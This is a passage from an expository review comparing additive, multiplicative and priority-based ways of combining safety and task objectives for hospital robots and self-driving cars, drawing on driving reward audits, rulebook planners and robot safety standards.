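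Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem assumes Harsanyi's three premises and dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. If the objectives may have any preferences that fit these assumptions, and each objective makes some difference, no overall preference that depends only on the present state and the plan satisfies all the assumptions.

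The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, by which the overall value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two objectives. Each objective discounts by its own factor, so today the agent gives tomorrow's values weights of w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. When tomorrow comes, an agent that looks only at the present state uses w₁ and w₂ again. The two sets of weights are guaranteed to rank plans the same way only if γ₁ = γ₂. The result complements Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes the same discount factor for every objective.

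### What the agent has to remember

The remedy is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. In the example, both weights start at 1. They fall to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after one day, and to 0.25 and 0.81 after two. On the second day, playing instead of working gains 0.25 and loses 0.27, so the agent keeps to its plan and works.

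The combined reward for a day of play now depends on what came before, although neither objective's own reward does. Storing the whole history would be computationally demanding. With ten states and four actions, Pitis's formula for the number of histories gives 14¹⁰, or about 290 billion, after only ten steps. Instead of storing the history or past rewards, the agent can store one extra number per objective, which records that objective's accumulated discounting relative to that of the overall value. If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to count steps, because the weights then depend only on how many have passed.

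The larger problem is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. After ten days, the weight of play is only about 0.3 per cent of the weight of work, and it keeps shrinking. This would serve a hospital poorly if its needs changed, because the robot would still be following a plan that suited the first day. Pitis argues that people should not have to live by their ancestors' preferences, and proposes two compromises.

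One option is to reset the weights every N steps, which in the example makes the agent play once every N days. The other, historical discounting, lets older preferences fade gradually. A parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the accumulated weights the agent keeps at each step. Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's preferences shift over the first ten steps towards occasional play. With η = 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for full commitment and 2.635 when η is 0. The agent can still follow the change in preferences while losing only a little consistency.

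Another solution is to give every objective the same discount factor. Pitis asks whether an objectively correct factor exists that would justify this, but leaves the question open. The case for a common factor is good when one hospital sets all the objectives. If safety had a factor of 0.5, an injury ten steps away would count for about a thousandth of an injury now, which few hospitals would accept. The designers can express the urgency of a delivery through a task reward that falls with every minute since the request. The robot's state must then include that time, so this solution also relies on a clock.

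A common discount factor is harder to justify when the robot serves several people, because it overrides what at least one of them wants when their own factors differ. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), one agent acts for Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, and Bob, whose factor is 1/3. They receive the same rewards, but the best time for the agent to move from one state to another depends on both factors.

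## The schemes in robots that act near people

Engineers have built weighted sums, priority orders and mixtures of the two into vehicles and small robots. Much of the published evidence concerns road vehicles, which, like the hospital robot, should arrive on time without hitting or frightening anyone. Their designers also had to choose specific numbers, from which we can calculate how much risk they accepted.

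### Crash rates that weighted sums accept

Systems that learn to drive by trial and error usually receive a weighted sum of rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on such systems and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher total. This can happen when the penalty for crashing is smaller than the reward the car has already received for progress.

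A second calculation gives the crash rate at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and solve

p × (reward for a successful trip) + (1 − p) × (reward for a crash) = reward for staying parked

Let p be the probability of completing a trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. At that probability, the car averages p/(1 − p) successful trips per crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. Suppose the reward is 0 for staying parked, 1 for a successful trip and −9 for a crash, and each trip is 10 kilometres long. Then p is 0.9, the car averages nine successful trips per crash, and driving has a higher expected reward than parking if the car averages more than 95 kilometres per crash. To require a million kilometres between crashes, a designer would have to make the crash penalty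 about 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine results with a low standard for human drivers, the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. They estimated this rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would be acceptable. One of the nine comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world standards should not apply to it.

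These figures are crash rates that would be acceptable under the reward functions, and the trained cars may have crashed more or less often. The sample is also small and covers published research rather than commercial vehicles. But the calculation takes a few minutes and shows a trade-off that is hard to see in a list of weights.

One argument for light penalties is that a car which drives badly at first may correctly learn from a heavy penalty that it should not move at all, and then never learn to drive better. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a good driving policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

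All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had set up a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably. Hayes and colleagues criticise this practice. Knox and colleagues add that weights tuned this way may suit only the conditions and the learning algorithm that the designers used in testing.

Changing the weights also cannot make up for poorly chosen objectives. In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward functions rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of the results of good driving. One penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Designers can count the same harm twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair costs, since both include damage to the car.

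Progress towards a destination is hard to score. If each kilometre earns the same reward, a car that always stops halfway scores as well on average as a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes. A hospital would presumably also prefer a delivery robot that completes half its trips, because medicine left halfway to the ward is worth much less than half as much as medicine that arrives.

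One suggested scheme expresses every objective in money, so that the designer can add them up without choosing weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. Other prices are much harder to find. A driver who brakes later than the passengers would may frighten them, even when the car is safe throughout, and no government agency publishes a price for that fear.

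### Rulebooks for vehicles

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy ranked objectives by priority instead of weighting them. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with severity. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists keeping clear of pedestrians, obeying the speed limit and reaching the goal as examples of such rules.

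One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. When the rules form a single ranked list, this is lexicographic order. Designers can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane, and the rulebook ranks getting past it above both lane keeping and clearance but doesn't rank those two against each other. Squeezing past inside the lane violates the clearance rule, and crossing the line violates the lane-keeping rule, so neither trajectory ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings of these two rules in the planner of a test car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path crossed the line when clearance ranked higher and stayed inside the lane when lane keeping did.

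The car always has a best available option because no trajectory is forbidden outright. If a collision with a person is unavoidable, for example, a rule that measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies still favours braking as hard as possible. A hard limit does not guarantee that such an option exists.

Another of their tests shows that the order of the rules can have unwelcome effects. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead and were approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second each second, so it could not stop in time. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When a rule against collisions that were the car's own fault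 ranked above a rule against collisions caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it had a faster collision with the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. Because the ranking was strict, avoiding fault took priority over reducing the impact speed, however large the difference in speed.

Rulebooks do not remove the need for weights either. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Many rules would therefore share a group. Censi and colleagues allow designers to add up the violations of equally ranked rules, using positive weights. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats weighted methods as the case in which all rules are equally important. Equal rank alone gives only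 Pareto dominance, so the choice of weights needs its own justification.

A planner with a sensible priority order can still break rules needlessly if it does not look far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car that overtakes a long truck while approaching a no-overtaking sign. Over the next few seconds the car obeys every rule, but by the time it reaches the sign it can no longer get back into its lane. The proposed system looks for the sign as far ahead as its sensors reach and returns to the lane early.

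### Whether people agree with the rulebooks

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a rulebook against human judgements. They wrote 19 driving rules and grouped them by purpose, such as safety, road structure and making the car predictable to others. They used a public dataset of paired trajectories in 92 traffic situations, with people's preferences within each pair. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference on 80.9 per cent of the pairs. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 82.3 per cent after training on the same kind of judgements. Individual people agree with the majority about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

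When Chang and colleagues tuned the order of the lower groups separately for each situation, agreement rose to about 86 per cent, though part of the gain may reflect the freedom to fit each situation. In one scene where the default rulebook and most people disagreed, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook favoured an evasive manoeuvre such as changing lanes, because it ranked clearance above predictability, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that responsibility matters here, since the pedestrians had reduced the distance themselves. People might also dislike a hospital robot that swerves whenever a patient steps towards it.

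The exact formula for a rule can also change the rulebook's preferences. For the rule about staying on the correct side of the road, Chang and colleagues compared a version that checks the whole outline of the car with one that checks only its centre. The change reversed 69 of the rulebook's preferences and lowered agreement by two percentage points. Replacing the worst clearance violation in a trajectory with the sum of all clearance violations reversed only six preferences.

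Chang and colleagues grade driving systems by turning the priority order of the rules into a weighted sum. Each violated rule adds 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four strictly ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so violating the top rule counts for more than violating the other three together, which adds up to 7. This works because each rule counts only as violated or not, which is also why finite weights work in Nayebi's design. But it means that touching the centre line for a moment counts as much as driving on the wrong side for a minute.

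One study used a rulebook of prioritized rules to grade two simulated drivers, a conventional planner that follows a given path and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians, the learning agent broke at least one rule in 96.9 per cent of runs and the planner in 76.6 per cent, but their average grades were almost the same, at 0.134 and 0.127 on a scale where 1 means breaking every rule. In near-accidents without pedestrians, the planner did much worse than the learning agent, averaging 0.470 against 0.252. The rates of rule-breaking are high partly because a search program looked for settings in which the drivers would fail. Neither driver was given the rulebook as its objective, so these results give little evidence of how well a system that plans by priority would do.

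### A risk limit for each rule

A car is never certain to avoid a collision, so strict priority faces the objection that tiny risks would decide every choice. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule its own measure of risk q and its own acceptable limit. The planner compares policies by their excess risks,

excess = max(0, q − limit)

starting with the highest-ranked rule. This works like the safety threshold in the corridor. Policies within the limit tie, so the next rule decides between them, and above the limit the planner takes the lowest risk available.

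Risk can also be measured over only the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, for example, averages a fixed share of them, such as the worst 5 per cent. Suppose one policy causes a violation of 1 on every pass, while another causes none on 95 passes out of 100 and a violation of 20 on the other five. Both average 1 over all passes, but over the worst 5 per cent the first averages 1 and the second averages 20. Different rules can use different measures, so a designer could judge collisions by their worst cases and comfort by its average.

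Finding the best policy is difficult because the planner may be able to estimate risks only by simulation. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm divides the possible policies into boxes and tests the policy at the centre of each. It also needs an upper limit on how fast risk can change from one policy to another. If the risk at the centre is 0.5 and can change by at most 0.2 within the box, every policy in the box has a risk of at least 0.3. The algorithm can discard the box if it has already found a policy with a risk of 0.25. It can stop at any time and give a limit on how far its answer is from the best one. These guarantees fail if the assumed rate of change is too low, and a designer may struggle to justify a rate when a slight change in steering can turn a near miss into a collision.

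### Indecision between two people in danger

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a priority rule. Other small robots stood in for people, and the danger was a hole in the ground. The robot simulated the consequences of its possible moves. If some moves were safer for a person than other moves, it chose among the safest. Otherwise it chose by its own safety and its goal. Unlike the childcare robot at the lake, it had no reason to create a danger, because the rule gave it no credit for rescues.

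When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot blocked their path and prevented the fall. When two did, it failed to save either in 14 of 33 runs. It chose whom to save afresh about twice a second, with no memory of its previous choice, so it could set off towards one person, turn back towards the other and reach neither in time.

Ranking people above the robot doesn't settle which person to help when two need it, because both have the same rank. Small changes in their positions, or in the robot's estimates of them, can then reverse the choice. A weighted sum of the two people's risks would have the same problem if the robot recalculated it from scratch each time. One remedy is to continue the current rescue unless the alternative becomes better by a set margin. A hospital robot needs a similar rule when two people approach from opposite sides, or it may turn back and forth between them.

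### Priorities and sums in one planner

Strict priority can take too long to compute in a moving vehicle, because the planner has to solve one optimisation problem for each rank and hold the result fixed while it solves the next. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses large weights instead. Its planner, a research prototype from the truck company Torc Robotics, sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It squares the violation in each tier and multiplies it by a weight that is much larger for the higher tiers.

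Hajieghrary and colleagues state that this favours safety but does not give it strict priority, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss of safety. Squaring the violations guarantees this trade-off for the smallest ones, because no finite weight eliminates them, as in the earlier example with a task score of √(1 − s). A penalty proportional to the violation would avoid this, but they chose squares because they made the solver more reliable.

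The planner gives all the rules in a tier one shared violation variable, which at each moment must be at least as large as the worst violation among them. While one safety rule is badly violated, the others can be violated to the same extent without increasing this variable. The violations also need comparable units, but in the published formulas the collision rule subtracts squared distances while the road-edge rule uses plain distances. With a safe distance of 2 metres, passing another car at 1.5 metres gives a violation of 4 − 2.25 = 1.75, the same as exceeding the limit at the road edge by 1.75 metres.

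The planner chooses a new path ten times a second. In tests on 150 recorded traffic scenes, it took a median of 28 milliseconds, though the slowest case took 104, slightly longer than one cycle. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared its compliance with that of the human drivers in the recordings. Over 16 safety and traffic rules, the average difference was only 0.04 percentage points. The planner did worse than the drivers on some rules, mostly in the hardest scenes. Its compliance was 2.9 points lower for staying off surfaces unfit for driving and 2.3 points lower for the speed limit. The planner also records how far it violated each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can see afterwards which rules it broke.

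In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) combine several schemes to divide risk among road users. The planner estimates each person's risk as the probability of a collision times the likely harm. It then adds weighted terms for total risk, inequality between people's risks and the risk to the worst-off person, along with a term for responsibility. It also applies a maximum acceptable risk. They analysed the effects of these principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

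A simplified version with the first three terms shows how they interact. Suppose plan A gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.04 and the car's passenger none, while plan B gives each a risk of 0.025.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Difference between the two people | 0.04 | 0 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Sum with equal weights of 1 | 0.12 | 0.075 (best) |

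Plan A has the lower total risk but is worse on both other terms. If those two terms share the remaining weight equally, plan A is better overall only when total risk has more than about 73 per cent of the weight.

The inequality term can reward levelling down, which means making one person worse off without helping anyone else. If the passenger's risk in plan A rises from 0 to 0.04, total risk rises by 0.04 and inequality falls by 0.04, so with equal weights the sum stays at 0.12. The planner then scores both versions of the plan equally, although the passenger is in more danger and the pedestrian is no safer. If inequality had more weight than total risk, the planner would choose the more dangerous version. Designers who use an inequality term should therefore give it less weight than total risk. The worst-off term does not have this problem, because it never improves when somebody's risk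 rises.

### How human drivers trade safety against progress

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, asked which scheme best describes how people drive. They used drone recordings of 1,667 turns at a busy intersection, 2,441 entries into a roundabout and 288 encounters with pedestrians at a crosswalk. They modelled each case as a game in which the choice is to wait or proceed, and every action has a safety score and a progress score between −1 and 1. They then looked for weights, or a safety threshold, that would make the driver's actual choice the best one.

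In one of their examples, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the driver waits and w is the safety weight, then

0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + 1.0(1 − w)

so w must be at least 0.39. Under the threshold rule, an action whose safety score is at or below the threshold receives that safety score, and any other action receives its progress score. A driver who waits here must have a threshold of at least −0.9.

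Some set of weights fitted every choice in the data. If drivers respond to what others actually do, a threshold fitted every choice at the crosswalk, 96.9 per cent at the roundabout and 68 per cent at the intersection. The perfect fit for weights is weak evidence, because with two actions and two objectives some weights will fit any choice that is not dominated.

In a stricter test, Sarkar and colleagues trained a model on four fifths of the cases to predict a driver's weights or threshold from the place, manoeuvre and speed, then used those values to predict behaviour in the remaining fifth. They repeated this with 30 random divisions of the data. Both weighted sums and thresholds fitted this way predicted behaviour better than fixed equal weights. Weighted sums were more accurate at the intersection and the roundabout, and thresholds at the crosswalk. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that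 thresholds describe people better in situations that call for more caution, such as those involving pedestrians.

The result fits the idea that drivers stop trading safety for speed once a pedestrian is at risk, but it rests on only 288 crosswalk cases. The threshold formula is also odd, because it compares one action's safety score with another's progress score. With a threshold of 0.5, an action with safety 0.4 and progress 0.05 receives 0.4, while an action with safety 0.6 and progress 0.1 receives 0.1. The formula ranks the first action higher although the second is safer and faster. A threshold rule without this flaw might fit the data better or worse.

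Most of the estimated weights lay near 0 or 1, probably more because of the estimation method than because of the drivers' priorities. Whenever several weights fitted a choice, the procedure selected those that gave the chosen action the highest utility, which favours extreme weights whatever the drivers had in mind. In the right-turn example, every safety weight from 0.39 to 1 fits, and the procedure selects 1. Sarkar and colleagues take the extreme weights to mean that drivers usually concentrate on one objective.

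Even an accurate description of drivers would not show designers what a robot should do. For example, drivers who travelled faster tended to have lower safety weights, and a hospital has no reason to copy those lower weights in its robots.

### Limits that safety standards set

Standards for robots near people handle the most serious dangers outside the utility function. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, describes two main ways to do this. Its content is now part of the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218.

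The first method limits the force and pressure of any contact, with separate limits for different parts of the body based on the onset of pain. For example, when a robot presses a person against something, the force limit is 140 newtons for the chest and 65 for the face.

The second method requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. Leaving out margins for measurement errors, the required distance is

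(person's speed × time until the robot has stopped) + (robot's speed × reaction time) + braking distance

The usual assumption is that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then slows by 2 metres per second each second. At 1 metre per second it needs 0.6 seconds to stop. In that time the person walks 0.96 metres, and the robot travels 0.10 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, so the required distance is 1.31 metres. At 0.3 metres per second the required distance is about 0.45 metres.

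Service robots fall under other standards. ISO 13482 (2014), for personal care robots, relies more on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which the manufacturer uses to set limits on speed and force and the distances at which the robot must stop.

Such limits discard options before the robot combines any scores. If they rule out Fast in the corridor, the robot chooses Moderate by the equal-weight sum, at 0.60 compared with 0.55 for Wait, with the weights unchanged. It must still choose among the remaining options. The distance formula allows it to pass slowly at half a metre or quickly at a metre and a half, and which is better depends on how the hospital values time, space and people's comfort. Summing these scores is easier to defend when the limits are in place, because no choice of weights can make the robot violate them.

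The hard limits do not cover everything that people mind, such as being startled, so avoiding fear has to be one of the objectives. The limits can also stop the robot. In a crowded corridor, somebody may always be closer than the required distance, and the robot stands still until the crowd has gone, even if it is carrying medicine that is urgently needed.

### Practical comparison of the schemes

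Multiplicative schemes are largely missing from this evidence. Knox and colleagues mention one in passing, as a case where a sum would be wrong. If success means arriving without a collision, a trip scores 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, which is the product of two yes-or-no scores. By their own test, this scheme is dangerous. A parked car and a crash both score 0, so any chance of success, however small, makes driving better than staying parked. The car would never freeze, but it would set out even on a trip with a 99 per cent chance of a crash.

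The table compares the three schemes on four practical points. "Audit" marks calculations from published designs, which lie between theory and experiment.

| | Additive | Multiplicative | Lexicographic, safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | Depends on the size of the harm penalty relative to the task reward (theory). All nine driving rewards accepted more crashes than drunk teenagers have (audit). | Can be almost unlimited if standing still scores zero (theory). | The lowest available, or anything up to a threshold if there is one (theory). |
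| Freezing in place | Likely if the harm penalty is large compared with the task reward (theory). | Unlikely if standing still scores zero (theory). | Likely without a threshold whenever standing still is safest (theory). A robot with two people to save dithered and saved neither in 14 of 33 runs (experiment). |
| Sensitivity to wrong scores | An error changes the total by the error times its weight (theory). | Errors in scores near zero matter most (theory). | A tiny error in the first score can decide the choice (theory). Changing the formula for one driving rule reversed 69 preferences (experiment). |
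| Ease of inspection | Each objective's share of the total is visible (theory), but the accepted crash rate appears only after a calculation (audit). | The effect of one score depends on the others (theory). | One rule decides each comparison (theory). A driving rulebook matched people's preferences about 81 per cent of the time (experiment). |

The lexicographic column has the most experiments, but none of them compared a sum with a priority order on the same machine, so Winfield's robot might have dithered just as much under a sum. Strict priority does have a theoretical advantage for inspection. Shakerinava and colleagues show that one deterministic policy is best from every starting state, so an inspector who puts such a robot in the same situation twice should see it do the same thing if its sensors give the same readings.
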